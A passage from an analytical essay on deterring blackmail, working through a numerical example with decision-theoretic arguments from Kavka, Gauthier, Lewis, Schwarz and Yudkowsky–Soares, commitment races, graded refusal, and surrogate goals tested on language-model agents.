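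Punishment can also start a longer fight. If the blackmailer retaliates by spending 5 to impose another 20 on the target, punishing costs the target 25 instead of 5. Punishing is then worthwhile only if it averts at least half of a 50-point threat. Binding itself to respond doesn't reliably solve this, because the target may get locked into a fight. Sawada and colleagues find another danger when the penalty for backing down is too small. Defenders who would back down can then imitate those who would fight, so challengers sometimes test a defender they suspect of bluffing and find that it was serious. As a result, the defender doesn't always do better when it can arrange a larger penalty for itself.

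The blackmailer's other choices also limit how harsh the punishment should be. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Similarly, if a minor assault and a murder both carry the death penalty, someone who has committed the assault faces no extra punishment for going on to murder. Stigler concludes that penalties must rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that extra harm brings extra punishment, which he calls marginal deterrence.

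Blackmail has two stages, making the threat and carrying it out, so a target has to decide how to divide the punishment between them. Suppose every target who refuses to pay imposes a total punishment of 20 on a blackmailer who carries out its threat, with some or all of the 20 imposed for the threat alone. A blackmailer with many targets may carry out its threat against one to keep another paying.

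| What the 20 is for | Payoff after a refusal if it drops the threat | Payoff if it carries out the threat | Share that must pay for bluffing to be profitable | Chance of keeping one other payer that makes an example worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for making the threat | −21 | −23 | 70% | 7% |
| Half for each | −11 | −23 | 55% | 60% |
| All for carrying it out | −1 | −23 | 10% | no chance is high enough |

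The last column divides the extra loss from carrying out the threat by how much better off the blackmailer is with a payer than with a refuser. In the top row, this is 2 divided by 30, so making an example is worthwhile at about a 7% chance, compared with 20% without any punishment. Punishing only the threat therefore makes the blackmailer more willing to do the harm, because doing it brings no further punishment from the target and the blackmailer has a strong reason to prevent another refusal. Punishing only the harm protects refusers but hardly discourages bluffers. Dividing the punishment between the threat and the harm deters bluffs somewhat less than punishing only the threat, but it gives the blackmailer a strong reason not to carry the threat out.

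Reversing the gains from blackmail can make it unprofitable without a harsher punishment. LessWrong's history of Roko's basilisk quotes a 2010 comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ignoring such threats and leaving a well-designed future AI to cancel the effects of anything people had done because of real blackmail. The blackmailing agent would then have no motive to threaten anyone. In the running example, this would mean taking the 10 back from a blackmailer who had been paid. The blackmailer would end up at −1 however many targets gave in, without anyone having to harm it further. Reversing payments reliably enough is difficult, because the blackmailer still profits from payers if more than one payment in ten escapes reversal.

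Some imagined agents threaten to invert others' values, that is, to bring about whatever those others most want to prevent. Yudkowsky thinks one should oppose such agents, but not by threatening to invert their values in return. The limits on severity are a reason to agree, even if the threat would deter. Inverting someone's values is close to the worst thing one could do to them, so it leaves no heavier penalty for a worse offence, and a blackmail target that misidentified the culprit would inflict it on an innocent party. Opponents can still disarm the agent, refuse to deal with it or take away what it gained.

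## Whether to carry out a punishment that failed to deter

Once a blackmailer has sent a threat, nothing the target does can deter that threat. Suppose the target in the running example has refused, the blackmailer has carried out the threat, and the target is at −50. Retaliating would now take it to −55. If no other blackmailer will hear about it, the target gets nothing in return, so not retaliating seems better. But if a blackmailer can foresee that the target won't retaliate, the planned punishment won't deter them.

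Readiness to retaliate can still greatly reduce a target's average loss. Suppose a target that always refuses has a 50% chance of receiving a threat, which the blackmailer then carries out, and that a known readiness to retaliate would lower that chance to 10%. The target's average loss would fall from 25 to 5.5. But if the threat comes anyway, the target can save 5 by not retaliating.

### Arranging for the punishment to happen

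The usual practical answer is for the target to remove this choice in advance. Schelling pointed out that someone trying to deter others can gain by having fewer options. A target could leave evidence against the blackmailer with a lawyer, under irrevocable instructions to send it to the police if the compromising letters ever appear. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes handing control of the punishment to a "retaliation-agent", either a machine that strikes back automatically or a person known to be eager to punish. A prosecutor who builds a career on convictions would qualify, since he doesn't bear the loss of 5 that discourages the target from punishing.

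A target can also remain free to choose but stake its reputation on retaliating. A shopkeeper who has told every gang in the neighbourhood that he always goes to the police will invite more demands if he lets one gang off. If he expects to lose more than 5 to those demands, he has an ordinary reason to retaliate. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, notes that there is no paradox in such cases, because retaliation serves a purpose when the time comes.

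These arrangements can go wrong. The lawyer will send the evidence even if somebody else leaked the letters, and an eager prosecutor may press on when the target would rather settle. The arrangements also take time and money to set up, which is hard to justify for someone who doesn't expect to be blackmailed.

Anger may also commit a person to retaliate, without any preparation. The economists Jack Hirshleifer (in a 1987 essay on emotions as guarantors of threats and promises) and Robert Frank (in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*) argued that a person who predictably loses his temper has a commitment that a calm person lacks. He retaliates because he wants to, even when it harms his other interests, and people who know this leave him alone. Frank also asked how people would recognize such a temper. It would deter nobody if anyone could fake it, so it matters that people can't fully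 control their faces and voices.

In the running example, a target whose anger makes revenge worth more than 5 will retaliate willingly. Refusing a committed blackmailer takes much stronger anger, because paying would save the target 40. So anger can guarantee punishment more easily than it can guarantee refusal.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar suggestion about pride. A man who would rather bring his blackmailer down with him than submit has good reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this about him will rarely try. He can still be a causal decision theorist, choosing the act whose effects he judges best. Schwarz would design a successful agent for a world like ours by giving it such feelings, without changing its decision theory.

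### Intending to do something wrong

When neither a lawyer nor anger settles the matter, the target still has to decide whether to carry out a punishment that failed to deter. Philosophers first argued about this in connection with nuclear deterrence, where the planned punishment was appalling as well as useless. Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity.

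Kavka defines these as cases where an agent can probably prevent a very harmful and unjust offence only by intending to harm innocent people in retaliation, and where that intention would very likely work. Both the offence and the retaliation would do enormous harm, but the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less. If deterrence failed, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on.

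This contradicts a principle that Kavka finds, at least implicitly, in philosophers from Abelard to Kant, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle looks obvious when a man plans a murder and fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka replies that such intentions matter mainly because of the acts they lead to. An intention to retaliate also affects what other people do, and if it deters them, the retaliation never takes place. The agent may want to have the intention and have no desire to carry it out.

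Kavka argues, though, that a fully rational and moral agent can't intend an act she sees conclusive reasons against, even if she wants to form the intention and firmly pledges to carry it out. She would first have to become someone who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives, perhaps through some kind of reeducation. Kavka calls this self-corruption and thinks it could be her duty. For the same reason, it could be wrong for a vengeful person to reform. One objection is that she would do better to bluff, since an attempt to change her own character is so likely to fail. Kavka answers that she can try both, and that with enough at stake, even a small chance of changing her character would justify trying.

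Few cases of blackmail raise this moral problem. Taking a blackmailer to court is normally permissible, so the target's only reason not to do it is the loss of 5. The problem does arise if the punishment would be excessive or would hurt bystanders. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein takes a view similar to Kavka's, that a military commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would not ordinarily be permissible. Kavka expects real cases to be rare because bluffing usually has a fair chance of working.

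Lewis separates the moral paradox from one about instrumental rationality, meaning how well an act serves the agent's ends, whatever they are. The target in the running example faces only the paradox about rationality. Becoming ready to retaliate served the target's ends, but retaliating now doesn't.

### From a rational policy to a rational act

David Gauthier argued in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) that the target should carry out the punishment. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarizes his argument. Forming the intention to retaliate gives the agent the best expected result, so forming it is rational. If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, even when the act lowers the agent's payoff. A target that had good reason to adopt a policy of retaliation therefore has good reason to spend the 5.

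The argument is attractive because it would let a clear-headed target deter blackmail without self-corruption. If she knew that retaliating would be irrational when the time came, she could hardly intend it sincerely, and a perceptive blackmailer would notice. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only when a prior commitment ensures the retaliation. If they are right, a target still needs the lawyer or the machine to commit her in advance.

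Lewis rejects the step from the intention to the act. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be rational and the other irrational. Gauthier had said that nobody can consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the actions it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency in passing opposite judgments on two different things. He applies the same reasoning to people, and describes the crews of American missiles and bombers as men who did right by forming the intention and would do wrong by carrying it out, if nuclear deterrence really was a case of this kind. (He thought it wasn't.)

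Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, holds that forming an intention already commits a person to certain actions, beliefs, values and purposes. If so, an intention is more than a way to influence other people, and judging it separately from the act is less simple than Lewis suggests. Lewis himself notes that an intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so someone who makes himself intend to retaliate must also make himself want to. Retaliating would then satisfy one of his desires. Lewis answers that this makes it rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with all the others. That answer works for a calm man who has talked himself into a rage, but it is weaker for someone whose pride was always one of the things he cared about most.

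In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) applies Gauthier's principle to an extreme case. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. The first has become someone who carries out threats, and hopes to enslave the second by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The second becomes someone who ignores threats, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. By Gauthier's principle, it is rational for the second to keep the coconut and die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but would be irrational to act on it.

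Gauthier accepted this conclusion for a time and later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he added the condition that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent, when the time comes, expects to do better by carrying it out than if he had never adopted it. Keeping a promise can meet this condition. For example, a farmer who gains 10 from a neighbour's help with his harvest, and gives up 4 by helping the neighbour next week as promised, is still 6 better off than if he had promised nothing. Carrying out a failed threat does not meet the condition, because a target that retaliates ends up at −55 and would have lost at most 50 without its policy.

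The verdict changes if the plan covers a series of encounters. With the probabilities given earlier, a target that faces ten possible threats expects to lose 250 if it never retaliates and 55 if it is known to retaliate, including the cost of carrying out the punishment. The revised principle therefore counts mainly against retaliating over a threat that the target regards as the only one it will ever face.

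### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a conclusion closer to Gauthier's earlier one by a different route. They apply functional decision theory to a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that she can't stop once it starts. It will publish the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Since she doesn't want to ruin herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

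A causal decision theorist who receives her letter pays. The program is already running, nothing he does can change that, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she knows it is safe to send him the letter.

A functional decision theorist compares what happens under each possible output of her decision procedure. If the output on receiving such a letter is to pay, the blackmailer predicts this, starts the program and collects $1,000. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer predicts that and sends no letter. The theorist therefore loses nothing by refusing, so she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still takes account of the letter in her hand, because she asks what her procedure should output on receiving one, while allowing that a different output might have meant receiving no letter.

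They also point out that a causal decision theorist would pay to bind himself to refuse if he could do so before the blackmailer made her prediction. They argue that if binding oneself is rational, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had done so. Schwarz notes that their theory closely resembles Gauthier's earlier proposals.

Functional decision theory departs from Gauthier's 1994 position when a prediction goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a driver who finds someone dying in the desert. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy and will rescue him only if he is really going to pay her $1,000 in the city. Under both theories, the passenger should pay once he gets there, because his readiness to pay saved his life. Suppose instead that the blackmailer wrongly expects someone to pay, and he refuses. His policy of refusing has lost him $1,000,000, whereas a policy of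 paying would have lost him $1,000. Gauthier's revised test therefore no longer supports refusing, but functional decision theory still does, as long as such mistakes are rare enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate how rare. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Someone with a policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, and someone with a policy of paying loses $1,000, so refusing is still better. The two are equal at an error rate of 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the target should pay, but refusing would then lose only $110 on average. The intended figure is presumably 0.11%, which makes the loss $1,100.)

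In the running example, refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer threatens fewer than 20% of refusers by mistake. This limit is the same as the critical risk, but here the risk comes from mistaken predictions instead of blackmailers whom refusal can't deter. If the blackmailer also fails to threaten payers at the same rate, paying costs somewhat less on average and the limit drops to one in six.

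### Schwarz's objection and the replies

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and thinks the theory gives insane advice. In his example, a man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. The man is certain he will never be in such a position again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to anyone. Schwarz says that of course he should pay. It is irrelevant that people who refuse seldom receive such demands, because this man has already received one.

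The example has the same structure as Parfit's coconut, and much of its force comes from the extreme numbers. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. James, a commenter on Schwarz's post, pointed out in 2022 that the more often the blackmailer makes mistakes, the larger the demand the theory recommends paying. Schwarz answered that some possible blackmailer is accurate enough for the theory to recommend refusing the $1, which is enough for his objection. But no human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate, so in practice both theories would recommend that the man pay the dollar.

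The disagreement matters more in practice when the demand is larger relative to the harm. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers face the committed blackmailer of the running example, who threatens every payer and mistakenly threatens 5% of the refusers. The payers lose 10,000 in total. The 50 threatened refusers lose 2,500 in total, so refusers lose a quarter as much as payers on average, but each of those 50 would have been 40 better off paying.

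Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He prefers to compare how well agents do in the same decision problem, however they came to face it, and by that test the fifty refusers chose badly. He admits he can't prove that his test is better. The population average is clearly the relevant figure for someone choosing a policy before any threat arrives. The dispute is about someone who has already received the blackmail letter and has made no binding commitment.

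Defenders of functional decision theory have tried to show that even the man in Schwarz's example should refuse. A commenter argued in 2019 that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a functional decision theorist can't receive the letter, so the case in which the theorist does worse is impossible. Schwarz replied that he had always meant a fallible blackmailer. The LessWrong user dxu pointed out that the example doesn't explain why the man is facing a demand. He might be only a hypothetical man whom the blackmailer imagines while making her prediction, in which case his refusal prevents the real demand. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That confidence is reasonable if the blackmailer is merely a good judge of character, but it would be harder to justify if she predicted people by running exact simulations of them, since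 the simulated man would be equally sure.

In Schwarz's second example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children. James objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe that it was the same. A commenter in January 2022 complained that the example gives followers of the two theories different payoffs, since only the functional decision theorist risks never having existed. The example doesn't count against policies of refusal in general, because a target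 can consider how blackmailers respond to its own dispositions without considering everyone else who has ever used the same theory.

Causal decision theory has awkward cases too. In a discussion of aircraft autopilots in November 2022, Schwarz described three pilots with the same data who fly a plane by majority vote. One pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something is wrong and that the plane should divert. Under causal decision theory, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, so they divert even when nothing is wrong with the plane. Schwarz found this perplexing at first glance and thought such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

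He also complains that nobody has stated functional decision theory precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and Schwarz knows of no good account of how to reason from an impossible supposition. He wonders why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, which is at least possible. That would be enough for most blackmail. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes causal, evidential and functional decision theory in one notation, using diagrams of what influences what. (Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news.) A common notation makes the theories easier to compare, but a target still has to work out what the blackmailer's decision depends on.

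### Predicting refusal and predicting punishment

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the target's policy doesn't affect the harm she faces. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will respond by paying $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that the house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But her policy only affects when she gets a letter, not whether she has termites, so she should keep her $1,000.

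The same check distinguishes refusing from punishing. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer considers only whether the target will pay. Suppose the target also had a policy of retaliating, at a loss of $5,000 to itself, whenever it received a letter and refused. If the blackmailer predicted perfectly, the target would never have to retaliate. With an error rate of 0.09%, the policy would cost the target an average of $4.50 and prevent no letters, because the blackmailer doesn't consider what would happen after a refusal. A functional decision theorist would therefore refuse to pay and would not retaliate.

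Retaliation becomes worthwhile when the blackmailer is unsure whether the target will pay but can foresee how the target will respond if it doesn't. In the running example, a committed blackmailer needs a 25% chance of payment, and the prospect of retaliation raises that to 72%. If she can't read a particular target well and puts the chance at 50%, a policy of refusal that she can't detect won't stop her, but a visible readiness to retaliate after refusing will.

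| What the blackmailer considers before sending the threat | Effect of a policy of refusing | Effect of also retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this target | prevents no threats; the target loses 50 each time instead of 10 | prevents no threats and loses a further 5 each time |
| Only whether the target will pay | prevents threats, except where she misjudges it | prevents no more threats and loses a further 5 after each mistake |
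| Whether it will pay and whether it will retaliate | prevents threats if she can tell that payment is unlikely | can prevent threats even when she thinks payment fairly likely |

For a target that always refuses, retaliation is a good policy if it prevents at least one threat in eleven. If it does, functional decision theory recommends retaliating even against a blackmailer who misjudged the target and made the threat anyway. A causal decision theorist who had not committed himself beforehand would pay, and if he somehow refused, he would not retaliate.

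Blackmailers can probably predict payment more easily than punishment. The ransomware gangs described earlier read a company's accounts to estimate what it can afford, but the accounts don't show whether its directors will spend the following year helping the police. Even a target determined to punish may therefore need to show it, for example by telling the blackmailer about the lawyer's instructions before any threat arrives.

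## What to do when the blackmailer is committed too

A blackmailer can bind itself with any device that a target can use to commit to refusing, such as a bond, irrevocable instructions or a stubborn temper. It would commit to sending the threat and carrying it out, whatever the target has resolved to do. Suppose each side in the running example decides whether to commit without seeing the other's choice. The blackmailer's payoff is listed first.

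| | Target stays flexible | Target commits to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer stays flexible | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blackmailer commits to threatening | 9, −10 | −3, −50 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, the blackmailer commits and the target pays. In the other, the target commits and the blackmailer stays silent. The payoffs alone don't determine which outcome to expect. If each side counts on the other to give way, both commit and get their worst result.

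The blackmailer has an advantage when neither side can see whether the other has committed. A commitment to refuse that the blackmailer can't see can only hurt the target, but the blackmailer gains on average by committing as long as it thinks the target is less than 75% likely to have committed.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents are under pressure to commit as early as possible if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is worth more. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

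Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, rather than on the time at which it chooses. An agent that studies its opponent before committing may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate, so it has a reason to commit before learning about the opponent. Both would do better if both learned more before committing, but each gains by stopping earlier than the other.

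In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each side 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.7 and B about 3.3, two-thirds of what each could have used. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, each will see the other's honest claim as bullying, and they will go to war by carrying out their defensive commitments.

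If the target commits to refusing unless it finds that the blackmailer has already committed, it becomes the flexible target in the table, and a blackmailer who knows about this escape clause will commit and collect 9. A waiting period before commitments become binding might help, since both sides could withdraw on seeing a clash, but each would want the other to withdraw first.

Another defence is to avoid learning about the other side's commitment. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly puts on a blindfold gives the other driver no reason to throw out the steering wheel. This works less well if the agents can predict each other without exchanging messages. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, relied on a similar rule that an agent shouldn't simulate its opponent until it has committed. Within days its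 author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. Destructive fights are fairly rare among people, partly because people find it hard to make binding commitments. But he expects software agents to find this much easier, since they can alter their own code.

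### Is a promise to punish also a threat?

If agents learn to ignore threats, a blackmailer might also ignore the target's promise to punish it, since the target would rather not keep that promise and makes it only to influence the blackmailer. A blackmailer that ignored all such promises would send its demand anyway. If it were also committed to carrying out its threat, and the target kept its promise, the blackmailer would end up at −23 and the target at −55.

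One answer is to compare what each side gets by giving in with what it would get if the other side did not exist. A blackmailer who gives in to the promise of punishment gets 0, the same as if the target did not exist. A target who gives in to blackmail gets −10. An agent could therefore resist demands that leave it worse off than if the other side did not exist, but respect a promise of punishment from a target that asks only to be left alone. This rule matters when the blackmailer expects many targets to pay. A blackmailer who follows it leaves known punishers alone, instead of losing 23 to each of them by ignoring every threat.

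But a committed blackmailer may dispute the baseline, as the union and the city did in the firefighters' strike. Each side also gains from ignoring the other's commitment only if the other then gives way. Parfit made a related point about a person known to carry out all his threats. He could make only defensive threats, but he would be tempted to use the same reputation to demand the largest share of every joint venture. The case for punishment is therefore strongest when both sides agree on what would count as leaving the other alone.

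Threatening a blackmailer does not necessarily help its victim, either. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes a supplier and a buyer who each earn 10 when the supplier produces a lot and the buyer buys a lot. An outsider commits to giving the supplier 2 whenever it produces little, unless the supplier pays the outsider 3. The gift would make low production the supplier's better choice. The buyer would foresee this and buy little, and the supplier would earn only 6. The supplier therefore pays the outsider, which leaves it with 7.

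A second outsider now demands 2 from the first. If the first outsider refuses and the supplier declines its offer, the second will reward the buyer for buying a lot. With that reward, the supplier would earn 11 by declining, and the first outsider would have to hand over the promised 2. The supplier therefore still loses 3, of which the first outsider pays 2 to the second and keeps 1.

The supplier does better by making a counter-offer, in which it commits to declining the extortion and then giving the buyer 2 for buying a lot. The supplier ends up with 9 and the first outsider loses 2, so an outsider who foresees this has no reason to make the original offer. Rewarding the buyer reduces the supplier's loss from refusing, so the supplier doesn't have to punish anyone. Ramírez and colleagues also simulated players who learned by trial and error. Without a counter-offer, simulated suppliers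 learned to decline the extortion even though they got 6 by declining and would have got 7 by paying, so the outsider would have done better not to try.

### Giving in some of the time

A target can also use graded refusal, giving in less often the more unfair the demand is. Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which two people can share $10 only if they agree how to divide it. If one person demands $6 and the other thinks $5 is fair, the other agrees with slightly less than 5/6 probability. The demander then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more than the fair share. If he demands $9, the other person agrees with slightly less than 5/9 probability. The person facing the $6 demand averages about $3.33, while always refusing would give him nothing.

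Yudkowsky proposed this in reply to Kokotajlo. The probability depends on the size of the demand, not on when the demander committed to it, so committing earlier brings no advantage. The response isn't meant as retaliation, since an unfair demand may be an honest mistake about what is fair.

Mikhail Samin applies the method to a game of chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, she loses 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as fair. If one driver commits to going straight, the other swerves with 97% probability. The committed driver then gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, on average, slightly less than the fair 2. The other driver loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if she never swerved.

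Refusing 3% of the time is enough there because a crash hurts the aggressor so much. In the running example, carrying out the threat lowers the blackmailer's payoff by only 2, so the target has to refuse far more often. The blackmailer's fair result is 0, which it gets by staying silent. The target must therefore pay less than 25% of the time, or less than 72% if it also punishes whenever it refuses, by the earlier thresholds.

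| Target's policy | Committed blackmailer's average | Target's average loss when threatened | Better than always paying if the share of undeterrable blackmailers is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | −3 | 50 | 20% |
| Always refuse, then punish | −23 | 55 | 18% |
| Pay just under 25% of the time | just under 0 | about 40 | 25% |
| Pay just under 72% of the time, and punish after refusing | just under 0 | about 23 | 44% |

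Punishment is therefore useful even to a target that would rather avoid a fight. It lets the target give in much more often without making blackmail profitable, which reduces the target's losses to blackmailers who threaten it anyway. But the target must still refuse when the random draw lands on refusal, so it needs the same kind of commitment device as a target that plans to retaliate. The blackmailer must also believe that the draw is not rigged.

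The target also has to know the blackmailer's payoffs. Suppose the target pays just under 25% of the time because it believes the blackmailer is committed, but the blackmailer is really a bluffer who loses only 1 after a refusal. The bluffer then averages a profit of almost 1.5. To prevent this, the target would have to pay less than 10% of the time, which raises its average loss against a committed blackmailer to about 46. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to simply refuse.

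Disagreement about what is fair is less damaging under graded refusal than under an all-out commitment to punish. When A demands 6.7 in the earlier example and B thinks A should get 5, B accepts 75% of the time. On average A gets 5 and B gets 2.5, so they lose a quarter of what they could have shared but avoid a war. But a stubborn A can copy the method and refuse B's proposals more often the further B's idea of fairness is from A's. B would then have a reason to adopt A's idea, and agents would race to settle early on a self-serving standard of fairness instead of racing to commit.

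A blackmailer may also have committed before learning the target's policy. Graded refusal gives it a reason to regret the commitment, but it still makes the threat. Samin recommends giving even a completely unresponsive opponent the same answer, because an exception would encourage others to appear unresponsive. That is sensible if most blackmailers adapt to what they observe. If too many have committed on a mistaken guess, always paying would have been better, and the last column of the table shows when this happens. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such commitments, but he has said that he was describing properties a solution should have and did not know how to derive one from first principles.

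### Redirecting the threat

The target can instead try to make a carried-out threat less harmful. One way is to hand its decisions to an agent and give that agent an additional goal of preventing some act that doesn't harm the target. Blackmailers can then threaten that act instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

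*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

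In the running example, the target could instruct its agent to treat the blackmailer burning 2 of its own money as if it were the loss of 50. The blackmailer would still get 9 if the agent paid and −3 if the agent refused and the blackmailer carried out the threat, but the target's loss after a refusal would fall from 50 to 0. Surrogate goals like this one are therefore meant to limit the harm when both sides have committed, and they don't make blackmail less profitable.

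The blackmailer must also believe that the agent will respond to the surrogate threat just as it would to a real one. But the surrogate threat doesn't harm the target, so the target has a reason to tell the agent to refuse it every time. A blackmailer who suspects this will go back to threatening real harm. Even if the agent responds to both threats identically, the blackmailer has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The target can provide a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but that also changes how the agent responds to blackmailers who haven't noticed the surrogate goal.

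Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond identically to ordinary and surrogate threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and estimated how often a model gave in to each by sampling 20 answers. Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

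The experiment also tested whether the new goal affected unrelated decisions, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and more than 10% for simple instructions when the model could not reason before answering. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were old by the time the paper appeared. Some tended never to give in to threats, so the researchers had to prompt them to give in sometimes. The experiment didn't test whether a real blackmailer would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat.

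### Agreeing on a fallback

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, none ends up worse off and sometimes someone ends up better off. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that submit computer programs able to read one another's code. In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting for their owners by each choosing one of three slots. The first is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

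Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. Reading each other's code doesn't prevent this, since each has to submit its program before seeing the other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation clause to each program. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If those instructions clash and both clauses name the third slot as the fallback, the assistants choose that slot, and each owner gets 1 instead of 0.

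Under certain assumptions, each player provably does at least as well, by its own estimate, if it is willing to renegotiate. It should accept at least the fallback that gives each side the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve without making someone else worse off. In the meeting example, that is 1 for each. The players need not agree on a fair division, which avoids a major difficulty with graded refusal. But this fallback also makes it safer to be stubborn. An assistant that insists on its favourite slot now gets 3 if the other yields and 1 if the other insists too, so it has no reason to yield. If both would otherwise have agreed on the first or second slot, the fallback could reduce their combined payoff from 4 to 2.

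This problem is serious in blackmail. The running example has two efficient outcomes: silence, where both sides get 0, and payment, where the blackmailer gets 9 and the target gets −10. Across these outcomes, the blackmailer's lowest payoff is 0 and the target's is −10. When both have committed, they could reach these payoffs if the target gave up 10, of which 1 went to the blackmailer to cover the expense of sending the threat and 9 was destroyed. Both would do better than at −3 and −50. But the blackmailer would then earn 9 from every target that paid and lose nothing on those that refused, so it could profit however few paid.

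DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that other programs won't treat a program worse for being willing to renegotiate. A blackmailer that looked for targets with a renegotiation clause would violate the spirit of this assumption. Surrogate goals suit blackmail better because the blackmailer still loses 3 after a refusal, so a policy of refusing can deter it.

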